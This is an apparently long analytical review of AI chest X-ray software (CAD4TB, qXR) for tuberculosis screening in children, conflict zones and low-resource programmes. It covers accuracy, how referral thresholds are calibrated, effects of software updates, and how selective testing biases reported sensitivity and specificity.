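Children with tuberculosis carry fewer bacteria than adults and seldom cough up sputum, so a negative laboratory test is weak evidence that a child doesn't have the disease. WHO's 2022 algorithms for diagnosing children add up points for symptoms and, where there is an X-ray, for its findings. Huerga and Briskin (2025) describe an MSF study of these algorithms among children under 10 in five African countries. If software supplied the X-ray points, its mistakes would directly affect the decision to treat.

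In *Evaluation of AI-based computer-aided detection for chest X-ray interpretation*, Min tested that possibility on 665 of the children, all of whom had symptoms. The product was qXR version 4.2.1, which its maker had trained specifically for children. Three expert radiologists read each image, and their consensus was the reference standard.

| Country | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
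| Guinea | 0.68 | 0.42–0.94 |
| Niger | 0.74 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Nigeria | 0.80 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Uganda | 0.87 | 0.81–0.94 |
| All four | 0.76 | 0.72–0.81 |

With an overall AUC of 0.76, the software would rank about one in four pairs of children the wrong way round. Min treats 0.80 as the level where a tool starts to be clinically useful and concludes that this one is not ready. Guinea's interval is so wide that it includes chance performance, probably because few of the children were there. The difference between Niger and Uganda is less likely to be due to chance, because their intervals do not overlap.

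Min found that the software did better at sites with better images, in both technique and file format. Image quality is a plausible cause of the difference, but data from four countries can't prove it, because the children may also have differed in age, nutrition and severity of disease. The reference standard measures agreement with radiologists, so a child who has tuberculosis and a clear X-ray counts as healthy, and the software is scored as correct when it misses the case. Radiologists are also less certain about poor images, so some of the disagreement in Niger could be their error rather than the software's.

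Studies with laboratory confirmation from stable countries are no more encouraging. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* covers 179 patients under 15 at a Brazilian children's institute. CAD4TB version 7.1 detected 52% of the confirmed tuberculosis cases, at a specificity of 86.3%. Only 25 children had confirmed disease, so the true sensitivity could be from about a third to 70%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same images, as the Lusaka study did.

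Retraining on children's X-rays makes the software more accurate. Palmer, Seddon and colleagues (2023) adapted CAD4TB to South African children in *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*. *From gaps to progress*, a review of diagnosis in children, reports that the AUC rose from about 0.58 to 0.72 for identifying X-rays that suggested tuberculosis, and from about 0.68 to 0.78 for laboratory-confirmed disease. The same review puts CAD4TB version 7's sensitivity for confirmed childhood tuberculosis at 43–50%. A programme that uses software made for adults on children's X-rays would probably miss about half the confirmed cases, so a low score is not a good reason to send a sick child home.

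### When the image changes

An AI model can give the same patient different scores if the X-ray is taken differently. Portable X-ray units generally have weaker sources than hospital machines, so their images may be grainier, or may need a longer exposure, during which the patient's breathing can blur the image. Poor exposure can hide a faint patch on the lung or create a false one. Wounded and very sick people are often X-rayed lying on their backs, which lets fluid spread out behind the lung instead of pooling at the bottom.

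Before Gelaw and colleagues began their study, the makers of CAD4TB and qXR required a trial run on images from each model of X-ray machine. For CAD4TB, 10 of 13 models passed, and the researchers used images only from machines that had passed. Even so, CAD4TB returned no valid score for 207 of 2,812 people (7%), possibly because it rejected poor images, and the study left these people out of its CAD4TB results. A field hospital with only one machine, perhaps a donated model that nobody has checked, would still have to diagnose patients whose images the software couldn't score.

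Among the images the radiologists had accepted, minor quality problems made no clear difference to accuracy. This may not conflict with Min's result in children, because the radiologists had already rejected the worst images and adults can hold their breath when asked. More worryingly, the software didn't always warn the user about poor images, or about side views of the chest, which it cannot read, and sometimes produced a score anyway.

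WHO's recommendation doesn't cover hospitals with film X-ray machines, but their staff can photograph the film with a phone and run the software on the photograph. Ridhi tested this in *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, using 1,278 X-rays from a screening project in Bihar, a poor but stable Indian state. Each X-ray existed both as an original digital file and as a phone photograph of the printed film. A panel of three radiologists decided which X-rays showed signs of tuberculosis.

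qXR flagged 92.2% of the X-rays that radiologists called positive when it read the digital files, and 90.8% when it read the photographs. It cleared 82.1% of those they called negative from the files and 79.2% from the photographs. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the median score was 0.72 for both formats. But qXR did worse with the photographs on both measures, and the researchers designed the study to detect a gap of five points, so a loss of two or three points may well be real. The drop in cleared X-rays would mean about 29 more sputum tests for every 1,000 people with clear lungs.

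The conditions also favored the software. Staff put each film on a lightbox in a dark room, turned off the flash and held the phone parallel to the film. The films were printed from digital machines and were probably cleaner than film from an old analogue unit. The study had no sputum results, and three of the six researchers worked for Qure.ai, which makes qXR. The study supports photographing film carefully when there is no digital file, but it doesn't cover creased film held up to a window.

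None of these studies X-rayed the same patients on both a portable unit and a fixed machine. That comparison is probably the most useful one for a mobile team in a camp, and a stable hospital that owns both machines could do it fairly cheaply.

### War wounds, malnutrition and recent displacement

No published study appears to have measured how accurately CAD finds tuberculosis in people with war injuries, severely malnourished patients or people who have just fled, though some research comes close for each group.

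In wounded patients, an injury can look like disease. Khoroshun, Spuziak and colleagues (2024), writing from the war in Ukraine, explain that body armour can turn a penetrating wound into a blunt one, in which sudden compression bruises and tears the lung. A bruised lung appears on an X-ray as a cloudy patch, one of the signs that CAD4TB detects. The software would probably raise more false alarms in these patients, and might miss tuberculosis underneath an injury. *Patterns of thoracic injury in bomb blast victims* (Ahmad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the injuries of 130 people treated at a Pakistani hospital, without using AI. Running tuberculosis software on an archive like this would at least show how often blast injuries trigger it.

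*Artificial intelligence-assisted chest radiograph interpretation in Role 2 military field hospital settings* (Majovsky, Sedlak and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine military doctors, none of them radiologists, read 159 chest X-rays. The INSIGHT CXR software supplied a written description for 80 of the X-rays. Accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher with the software, a relative gain of 23%, which implies a rise from about 41% to 50%. The doctors read stored images under experimental conditions, and the aided and unaided X-rays were different. The result suggests that the software helps non-specialists read chest X-rays in general, but the study does not give its sensitivity or specificity for battlefield patients.

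Software that detects injuries on chest X-rays has been properly tested, but in peacetime. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compares the product Annalise CXR with radiologists on 1,404 patients at a major trauma centre, using CT scans as the reference standard. The software was better at detecting a collapsed lung and worse at detecting fractures of the collarbone, shoulder blade and upper arm. The evidence for bullets and shrapnel is weaker. *Advanced Interpretation of Bullet-Affected Chest X-Rays Using Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a bullet detector. Its developers found few public X-rays of gunshot wounds, so they made many of their own by adding simulated damage to normal images. *Artificial intelligence for surgical care in war-torn sudan* proposes using AI to read scans in Sudanese hospitals but has no accuracy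 data from them.

Malnutrition probably acts much as HIV does, by weakening the immune response that makes tuberculosis visible. This is an inference from biology, and it would mean lower sensitivity in the people most likely to die. The data to check it may already exist. *WHO algorithms could double number of children treated for TB*, from Doctors Without Borders (MSF), reports that MSF's study of the algorithms enrolled 1,846 children, some with severe acute malnutrition and some with HIV. Min reports accuracy by country, not by nutritional status. The software test covered four countries but not South Sudan, where MSF also enrolled children. MSF says the wider project also works in Afghanistan, Somalia and the Central African Republic, where the test could be repeated.

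The findings on HIV, older age and earlier tuberculosis in adults all come from stable countries. The effects are likely to have the same direction in a crisis, because scars and weak immune responses look the same there. Their size is much less certain, since it depends on how many such people there are and on the machine. The closest study in place and time, *Computer-aided diagnostic accuracy of pulmonary tuberculosis on chest radiography* (Abuzerr and Zinszer, 2023), compared CAD4TB with Xpert in Gaza's hospitals between December 2022 and March 2023, a few months before the war.

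## How is the referral threshold chosen when laboratory capacity is short?

A programme can start with the number of Xpert tests its laboratory can run in a day and choose the threshold score that would refer roughly that many people. It then checks how many more cases it would miss with a higher threshold. MSF did this in Manila and published the details in August 2026. WHO's method is more rigorous because everyone in the study has a sputum test whatever their score, but it needs more tests than a small programme is likely to have. Nearly all the evidence on thresholds comes from stable countries.

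### Why programmes cannot copy a threshold

A CAD score is not the probability that a person has tuberculosis. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports Xpert results for 1,148 people in Uganda who scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on qXR. Only 272 of them (23.7%) tested positive.

Each maker also has its own scoring scale. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of threshold research, cites Qin and colleagues' comparison of 12 products on the same South African X-rays. At a threshold score of 0.5, the weakest product found fewer than half of the people with tuberculosis and the best found 89.1%. Many makers do not recommend a threshold.

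The right threshold may also depend on the X-ray machine. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of machine in South Africa and Lesotho. Finding 90% of cases with CAD4TB version 7 required a threshold of 7 on one machine and 39 on another. These numbers are uncertain, because only 17 people with tuberculosis were X-rayed on the second machine, so one or two people's scores determined its threshold. The machines also served different groups of patients. The real differences between machines are probably smaller.

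A referral threshold taken from earlier studies can miss many people who should be tested. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes a community survey in rural South Africa that began with CAD4TB version 5 and a threshold of 60. Earlier studies, including one at an Indonesian diabetes clinic, had suggested that this threshold would find more than 80% of active tuberculosis. Among the first 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist later called abnormal. The survey was supposed to test everyone with an abnormal X-ray, though not all of them had tuberculosis. Staff had to visit people at home to collect sputum and could not reach 22 of them. The team then lowered the threshold to 25.

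### WHO's toolkit

WHO's April 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, describes a study in which people aged 15 and over from the population to be screened each have an X-ray, a CAD score and a sputum test. The programme uploads the results to an online tool, which calculates the sensitivity, specificity, number of missed cases and cost of testing at every possible threshold. Because people with low scores also give sputum, the programme can see how many ill people the software would have missed.

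This is also why the study is so large. The formula for the margin of error, rearranged, gives the number of ill people it needs:

number of ill people = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of five percentage points requires 138 ill people. Dividing 138 by the prevalence gives the number of people to test. If 10% are ill, as might be the case among patients with symptoms, that number is 1,380. It rises to 6,900 if 2% are ill and 27,600 if 0.5% are.

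At the toolkit's assumed price of $13 per Xpert test, the tests alone would cost about $90,000 at 2% prevalence and $359,000 at 0.5%. A laboratory that runs 30 tests a day, 20 days a month, would need almost a year to complete the study at 2% prevalence and nearly four years at 0.5%, and could test no one else during that time. WHO warns that the design may not suit places where fewer than 1% of people have tuberculosis. The programme also needs a study manager and approval from an ethics committee, which may charge about $1,000.

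A cheaper way to set the threshold is to use stored X-rays from 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 138 who tested negative. These people must resemble those the programme will screen, so records from a tuberculosis clinic can't be used to set the threshold for a camp, because clinic patients are usually sicker. The toolkit suggests that countries planning to buy CAD start collecting X-rays and sputum results beforehand. In a crisis, however, the population they were collected from may have since fled.

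The toolkit also relies on sites already having digital X-ray equipment, trained staff, electricity and internet. Nzimande and colleagues write that such studies are not always viable even in South Africa and Lesotho.

### How MSF set the threshold in Tondo

MSF developed a simpler method for its screening project in Tondo, a poor district of Manila, which is at peace and has a working health department. Like a large camp, Tondo is crowded, with about 69,000 people per square kilometre, and its residents often move away. The project sent an X-ray truck to different neighbourhoods about three times a week and screened whoever came.

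Between May and October 2022, before the software arrived, radiologists working at the site sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB version 7. The 224th-highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have led to the same number of tests. The team started at 25 to miss fewer cases.

By matching the radiologists' referral rate, the team hoped to make the software acceptable to staff without disrupting their work. But the software's 224 people need not be the same 224 that the radiologists chose, so an equal referral rate does not prove equal accuracy. A camp that has never had a radiologist also has no rate to match. It can still calculate the other number that MSF used, the highest referral rate the laboratory can bear:

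maximum referral rate = tests available per day ÷ people screened per day

In Tondo the laboratories could take 30 software referrals a day and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so on the busiest days the software could refer at most about 35% of them. More referrals would have delayed results, and some patients would have left the area before learning that they were ill. MSF also bought another GeneXpert machine and hired a technician to run it, and later added one more of each. A programme without that money could only raise the threshold or screen fewer people.

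The ceiling applied only to people the software referred. Anyone with a cough lasting two weeks or more, fever, weight loss, night sweats or blood in the sputum gave a sample regardless of their score, so the threshold mattered mostly for people who felt well.

Two weeks after the launch, the software had flagged 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. A threshold of 28 would have flagged only 29 of them, so the team adopted it. The evidence was weak, because with only 88 people the long-run rate could have been between about 27% and 48%. But over the following months, the rate at 28 stayed between 32% and 34%, just under the ceiling.

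In July 2023 the team raised the threshold again, to 32. This time the laboratory was keeping up with demand, and the team wanted to use its tests better. Of 473 people who had scored 28 to 31 and given sputum, seven (1.5%) had tuberculosis, compared with 3.5% of those who scored 32 to 35. After the change, the referral rate fell to 24.7%.

### What a higher threshold costs

In their Tondo paper, Carnimeo, Min and colleagues report how many tests each threshold would have required, and how many cases it would have found, among people who scored 28 or more before the July change. The last column of the table below gives the number of tests avoided per additional case missed when moving from one row to the next.

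| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Tests saved compared with 28 | Cases lost compared with 28 | Tests saved per case lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – | – | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 402 | 7 (2.1%) | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 963 | 26 (7.6%) | 30 |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 1,364 | 49 (14.4%) | 17 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 1,579 | 88 (25.9%) | 6 |

(The paper prints 29 cases at a threshold of 50, but its other rows imply 291.)

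The first increase in the threshold missed few cases for the number of tests it saved, and later increases would have missed more per test saved. At $13 a test, the 402 tests that MSF saved by moving to 32 were worth about $5,200, or $750 for each of the seven cases missed. At 28, the average case cost about $85 in tests to find. Some programmes would still pay $750 to find someone who may be infecting a crowded household, and others would spend it on screening another neighbourhood. Statistics can't settle that choice, which is why Chen and colleagues call a threshold a policy for allocating resources.

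CAD4TB's maker recommends a threshold of 60 for version 7, which would have missed more than a quarter of these cases. The paper's discussion puts the loss at 15.5%, but that figure covers only the 39 cases lost by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. The paper also gives sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. These figures are unreliable because raising the threshold never flags anyone new, so it can't increase sensitivity in the same group of people.

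All these losses are shares of the 340 cases that scored 28 or more. People who scored lower and had no symptoms gave no sputum, so the number of cases among them is unknown. It could be large, because version 7 missed about a fifth of confirmed cases in the rural South African survey even at a threshold of 20. But some of the seven cases lost at a threshold of 32 may have had symptoms, and those people would have been tested anyway.

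Screening yield is a poor guide to whether the threshold is right. In Tondo it fell from 4.9% at a threshold of 28 to 4.2% at 32, but the fall expected from the table was only to about 4.8%. The rest of the drop may be due to chance or to the truck visiting neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis.

Two other projects in stable settings show a similar trade-off. In a large Philippine case-finding project that Chen and colleagues review, raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Among people with diabetes in Karachi, raising CAD4TB's threshold from 50 to 70 missed 20 of 74 cases.

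A programme can sometimes find more cases with the same number of tests by raising the threshold, if its X-ray team can screen more people than the laboratory can serve. At a threshold of 28 in Tondo, 30 tests are enough to screen about 92 people and find between four and five cases. At 40, the software would flag only about 18% of people, so the team could X-ray roughly 160 people for the same 30 tests and find seven or eight cases. Tondo's truck could not screen that many in a day, but a team with two X-ray machines in a large camp might. But once everyone has had an X-ray, the programme can find more cases only by lowering the threshold and testing people it had cleared.

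### When the software changes

The maker of CAD4TB updates it about once a year. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran versions 5, 6 and 7 on X-rays of the same 9,912 people from the South African survey, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The versions ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, but scored them on different scales. The median scores were 28, 35 and 11. For each version, the table shows the effect of a threshold of 40 and the threshold that came closest to a senior radiologist's sensitivity of 80.8%.

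| CAD4TB version | People sent for a test at 40 | Confirmed cases missed at 40 | Threshold closest to the radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20.2% | 40 |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11.1% | 47 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33.3% | 20 |

If a programme moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40, it would send its laboratory less than a quarter as many samples and miss three times as many cases. An overworked laboratory might welcome the smaller workload. Nzimande and colleagues found a similar shift between the versions. To find 90% of cases, they needed a threshold of 52 with version 6 and about 21 with version 7.

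An update can also raise scores, so that keeping the old threshold sends the laboratory many more samples from healthy people. Chen and colleagues reported that the median score on one set of X-rays rose from 0.35 to 0.61 after an update to Lunit's INSIGHT CXR, and specificity at the old threshold fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

Two hospital programmes in or near crisis settings use a referral threshold of 40. Abuzerr and Zinszer used it with version 6 in Gaza a few months before the war, and justified it only by citing the 2021 study from rural South Africa. In that study, version 5 performed like the radiologist at a score of 40, but version 6 did so at 47 or 48. Judging by the South African results, using 40 with version 6 probably sent too many people to the laboratory but missed few cases.

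Only 146 of the 1,237 patients in Gaza (11.8%) scored above 40, although all 1,237 had chest symptoms. In South Africa, where few participants had symptoms, 45.9% scored above 40 with version 6. Scores were higher still among Kenyans who gave sputum in the national survey. Mungai and colleagues report that three-quarters of those who tested negative scored at least 44 with version 6. Differences in patients, X-ray machines and image processing could all have contributed to Gaza's low scores, but nobody has tested which did. The threshold may therefore have been high for Gaza even though it was low for South Africa.

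The hospital in Batangafo also refers patients who score above 40, but MSF does not state the software version. It is probably version 7 or later, because the hospital got the software in 2024 and MSF was already using version 7 in Tondo in 2022. With version 7, a threshold of 40 would have missed a third of the confirmed cases in rural South Africa and 7.6% of the Tondo cases that scored 28 or more. The harm in Batangafo is probably smaller, because the doctor can order a test for someone with a low score.

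Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make companies tell users what has changed between versions, information that companies have treated as a trade secret. Chen and colleagues recommend that programmes stay on one version, run any new version alongside it before switching, and keep a way to return to the old one. They accept that this is not possible everywhere, and suggest that programmes with few resources at least record the version and watch the number of referrals.

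A small programme could also repeat the first step from Tondo by running its stored X-rays through the new version to find the score that refers the same share of people as before. This keeps the laboratory's workload steady but may not find as many cases. In rural South Africa, version 5 at a threshold of 40 referred 27.0% of people. Version 7 would refer the same share at a threshold in the mid-20s, but it needed a threshold of 20 to find as many cases as version 5, and at that threshold it referred 33.5%. Fehr and colleagues say it is unclear whether rerunning stored images is enough or whether each update needs a new pilot study.

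### Separate thresholds by age and sex

A laboratory with few tests finds the most cases by testing the people most likely to be ill, but the same score can mean different risks for different people. In the Ugandan study, 26.5% of the men who scored 0.9 or more and took an Xpert test were positive, compared with 17.5% of the women. The difference by age was larger in the same group, with 37.3% of those under 40 testing positive and 16.4% of those aged 40 or over. Older people were almost three times as likely as younger people to score at least 0.1, but the programme found tuberculosis about equally often in both age groups. Other lung disease probably explains many of the older people's scores.

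A human reader can take a patient's age into account. According to *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, current CAD products do not use such information to calculate the score, so users may have to adjust for it themselves.

Sung and colleagues screened 52,835 people around Kampala with qXR version 3.2 and eventually asked everyone who scored 0.1 or more for sputum. They divided them into four groups by age and sex and found the score in each group at which 2% of people would test positive, which means about 50 laboratory tests for each additional case. They did the same for 1%, or 100 tests per additional case, and compared the results with a single threshold that gave the same specificity.

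| | 50 tests per case | 100 tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Threshold for men aged 40 or over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Threshold for women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Threshold for women aged 40 or over | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Single threshold with the same specificity | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 91.0% |
| Sensitivity with four thresholds | 76.9% | 85.1% |
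| Sensitivity with a single threshold | 75.0% | 83.5% |

With the same number of false alarms, four thresholds find about two more cases for every 100 people with tuberculosis. The difference was just statistically significant at 50 tests per case (p = 0.046) but not at 100 (p = 0.18). Separate thresholds by age alone did not consistently help. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured their accuracy on the same people, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, and they call for others to check the result elsewhere. The sensitivities depend on the assumption that 0.1% of people who scored under 0.1 would have tested positive. If the true share were 0.3%, the sensitivities at 50 tests per case would fall to 63.8% and 62.2%, but the gap would be nearly the same.

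Lowering a single threshold does much more than introducing four. Going from 0.65 to 0.26 for everyone raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 83.5%, but it also raised the share of people without tuberculosis who were flagged from 3.9% to 9.0%. A programme that can run more tests should probably lower its single threshold before it introduces four.

Sung and colleagues expect separate thresholds by age and sex to cost very little to introduce. Chen and colleagues doubt that the small gain justifies rules that are difficult to manage. Under the toolkit's method, each of the four groups would need its own 138 people with tuberculosis, or 552 in all. The programme would have to reset four thresholds after every update, and staff would need to know each person's age, which some displaced people can't document.

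Using four thresholds also raises a question of fairness. At 50 tests per case, a 50-year-old woman who scores 0.85 goes home without a test, while a 25-year-old man who scores 0.5 gets one. The rule is consistent because each threshold corresponds to the same estimated risk, but it would be hard to explain to her. Some studies already find that CAD misses more women than men. In one, CAD4TB found 98% of the men with tuberculosis and 88% of the women.

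Another option is a statistical model that combines the CAD score with age, sex, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis. On existing data, a model described by Chen and colleagues raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity, but a camp clinic may not have all the information it needs. For people with HIV who have symptoms of tuberculosis or are seriously ill, WHO recommends a molecular test and a urine test at the same time. A low CAD score should not delay either test, even when the laboratory has few.

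## What can be learned when most patients are never tested or followed up?

Programmes that give Xpert tests only to people the software flags, as in Delhi, can learn what share of those people have tuberculosis but can't calculate sensitivity. Testing a small random sample of low scorers as well would give at least a rough estimate of sensitivity, but no programme in a crisis setting appears to have published one. Most also publish nothing about whether the patients they found recovered.

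### How selective testing distorts accuracy

Partial verification means giving the reference test to only some of the people in a study. It saves money, because Xpert tests are expensive and most people with low scores are healthy. But it biases the accuracy estimates if the score influences who gets the test. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe this bias as common in diagnostic test studies generally.

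Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The software flags 80 of the ill people and 180 of the healthy ones. The clinic then tests everyone the software flagged and one in ten of the others.

| | All 1,000 people | People the clinic tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, cleared | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Healthy, cleared | 720 | 72 |
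| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 80% | 29% |

The clinic never counts 18 of the 20 ill people the software missed, so sensitivity looks much higher than it is. It also never counts 648 healthy people the software correctly cleared, so specificity looks much lower. If the clinic tested no low scorers at all, it would calculate a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% for any software, however accurate.

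Something similar happened in north-east Nigeria, where the armed group Boko Haram and years of political instability have weakened the health service. For *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, John, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2023) took a battery-powered X-ray machine and qXR version 3 to 66 screening events in remote communities. They asked for sputum from everyone who scored at least 0.3 on qXR or reported a symptom of tuberculosis. When they compared several screening rules, this one had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Nobody outside the rule was tested, so the study could not identify any cases it missed or anyone it correctly cleared.

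Selective testing partly explains CAD4TB's low specificity among the migrants bound for the United States, and studies of qXR version 3 show how large the effect can be. Three evaluations that included only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays found specificities from below 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity. Sung and colleagues counted everyone they screened in Uganda, including the many people with clear lungs, and estimated a specificity of 83.6% at almost the same sensitivity.

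Well-funded studies also leave some people untested. Qin and colleagues compared 12 products using a South African survey of 35,191 people, in which staff asked 9,066 for sputum because they had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The comparison left out people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, and Qin and colleagues note that some of them might have had tuberculosis. If so, the products' sensitivities in the general population are lower than published.

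### The Gaza study

Abuzerr and Zinszer studied 1,237 hospital patients in Gaza shortly before the war and reported that CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 94.0% at a threshold of 40. Neither figure measures the software's accuracy, because nobody who scored 40 or below had an Xpert test.

The software scored 146 patients above 40. According to the abstract, all of them had an Xpert test, but the detailed results cover only 96 people, of whom 77 tested positive and 19 negative. A radiologist had also judged 96 X-rays suggestive of tuberculosis, and these are almost certainly the same 96 people, because the two groups match on every characteristic the study lists. Both contain 62 men and 34 women, 95 people who had coughed up blood and 50 who had previously had tuberculosis. The remaining 50 patients who scored above 40, 18 of whom had coughed up blood, apparently had no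 Xpert test.

| | Abuzerr and Zinszer's count | What the Xpert tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Scored above 40, has tuberculosis | 77 | 77 positive |
| Scored above 40, no tuberculosis | 69 | 19 negative, 50 not tested |
| Scored 40 or below, has tuberculosis | 19 | Nobody tested |
| Scored 40 or below, no tuberculosis | 1,072 | Nobody tested |

The reported sensitivity of 80.2% is 77 divided by 96. This calculation counts 96 people as ill and 19 of them as false negatives, or ill people the software cleared. But 19 is also the number of people who tested negative on Xpert. Under the study's procedure, the software had flagged those people by scoring them above 40, so they would be false positives. Perhaps Abuzerr and Zinszer took the radiologist's 96 suspected cases as the number of ill people. Either way, 80.2% is the share of tested people who tested positive, which is a positive predictive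 value for only the patients who had a test.

The specificity has the same weakness. Its 1,072 "true negatives" are the 1,091 low scorers minus 19, and none of the 1,072 was tested. The reported positive predictive value, 52.7%, is 77 divided by all 146 high scorers, so it counts the 50 untested high scorers as healthy. If all 50 had been ill, the value would have been 87%.

The true sensitivity depends on how many of the 1,091 low scorers had tuberculosis. The next table assumes that the 77 confirmed cases were the only tuberculosis cases among the high scorers.

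| Share of low scorers who were ill | Ill people whom the software missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 11 | 88% |
| 2.5% | 27 | 74% |
| 5% | 55 | 58% |
| 10% | 109 | 41% |

Any of these rows could be right. Tuberculosis is uncommon in Gaza, which favours the upper rows. But the low scorers were hospital patients with chest symptoms, and 103 of them had coughed up blood. They had a clinical examination instead of a sputum test.

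Studies elsewhere show that people with unremarkable X-rays can have tuberculosis. In the rural South African survey, Fehr and colleagues found that a radiologist had read the X-rays as normal for 19 of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis. *Refining research outcomes* covers a study of people in Mozambique, Tanzania and Zimbabwe who lived with a tuberculosis patient. Of the 1,498 tested at visits when they had neither symptoms nor a suspicious X-ray, 38 (2.5%) had a positive Xpert result. That share doesn't transfer directly to Gaza because household contacts have an unusually high risk, clinical officers rather than software read the X-rays, and some people had more than one test, which gives more chances for a false positive.

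The Gaza study contains one useful result. About four in five patients had tuberculosis when the software gave a high score, a radiologist also suspected the disease, and the patient had strong symptoms. But a radiologist who suspects tuberculosis would normally order a test anyway. The study has no test results for the 50 patients who scored high but whose cases the radiologist did not call suggestive of tuberculosis, so it can't show whether the software finds cases that a radiologist misses.

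The study's estimate of 3.5 tuberculosis cases per 100,000 people in Gaza also leaves out untested patients. It appears to be the 77 cases divided by a population of a little over two million. Those cases came from only four months, and from patients who reached a hospital and had a test, so the yearly rate must be higher.

### Testing a sample of people with low scores

The most direct remedy is to choose some low scorers at random and test them. A programme can then estimate sensitivity from three numbers:

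estimated sensitivity = cases among flagged people ÷ (cases among flagged people + share of the sample testing positive × number of people cleared)

If the Gaza researchers had tested 100 of the 1,091 low scorers and found one case, they would have estimated that 1% of the group, or about 11 people, were ill. Sensitivity would then be 77 ÷ 88, or about 88%. This estimate would be rough because it rests on a single positive result. The group could plausibly include anywhere from one to about 57 ill people, which puts sensitivity between roughly 57% and 99%. Three positives among 300 people would give the same estimate with a narrower range, about 73% to 95%.

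Even a rough range is useful, because it would still reveal a very bad result. If ten of the 100 tested positive, the programme would know that the software was missing more cases than it found.

Finding no cases in a sample of low scorers does not prove that low scores are safe, because with no positives among 100 people, as many as 3% of the group could still be ill. In Gaza, that would mean a sensitivity of about 70%. In an early study in Lusaka, Muyoyeta, Maduskar and colleagues asked every patient with suspected tuberculosis for sputum, whatever their score, and found no positive Xpert results among the low scorers (*The Sensitivity and Specificity of Using a Computer Aided Diagnosis Program*, 2014). This is reassuring about that clinic, but how reassuring depends on the number of low scorers.

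The sample must be random, for example every tenth person with a low score. If staff choose people who look ill, they will find too many cases, and if they choose whoever is still in the waiting room, they could find too many or too few. Testing low scorers only if they have symptoms, as in the Tondo project that Min describes, can't show how many cases the software missed among people without symptoms.

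Chen and colleagues recommend that validation studies either test everyone or test a random sample of low scorers and weight the results. Their proposed minimum package for low-resource programmes includes periodic random testing of this kind.

### Reweighting the results

When a study gives the reference test to some low scorers, but to a smaller share of them than of high scorers, statisticians can correct for the imbalance. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes how to apply the standard method, from Begg and Greenes, to breast cancer tests. Statisticians group people by their result on the test being evaluated and any other recorded information that influenced who had the reference test. In each group, they calculate the share of people with a reference test who are ill and apply it to the people without one. They can then calculate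 sensitivity and specificity as if everyone had had the reference test.

John and colleagues published enough detail on the Nigerian screening to try this. The last column of the table is a new calculation from their counts.

| qXR score | People X-rayed | People tested | Positive results | Estimated number ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 453 | 430 | 76 | 80 |
| 0.3–0.49 | 316 | 308 | 5 | 5 |
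| 0.2–0.29 | 247 | 59 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1–0.19 | 583 | 46 | 1 | 13 |
| Under 0.1 | 3,698 | 178 | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 5,297 | 1,021 | 85 | 127 |

John and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89.4% at a threshold of 0.5 (76 of 85 positive results). After reweighting, sensitivity falls to 63% (80 of an estimated 127 ill people). Specificity rises from the reported 62.8% to about 93%, because the calculation now includes thousands of healthy people with low scores.

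The 63% is probably too low. Reweighting assumes that within each group, people who had the test are as likely to be ill as people who didn't. Arifin and Yusof call this the missing-at-random assumption in a second 2025 paper, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. It doesn't hold in the Nigerian data, because among people who scored under 0.3, only 283 of the 2,436 with symptoms gave sputum, and none of the 2,092 without symptoms did. Those 283 were perhaps also sicker than the others with symptoms, since they could cough up a sample.

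If all 2,092 were healthy, and symptoms were equally common at each low score, the same method gives a sensitivity of about 74%. The numbers are also very small. One positive result in the lowest group represents 21 people, but by chance alone the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 100. Changing only that number can lower the first estimate from 75% to 36%.

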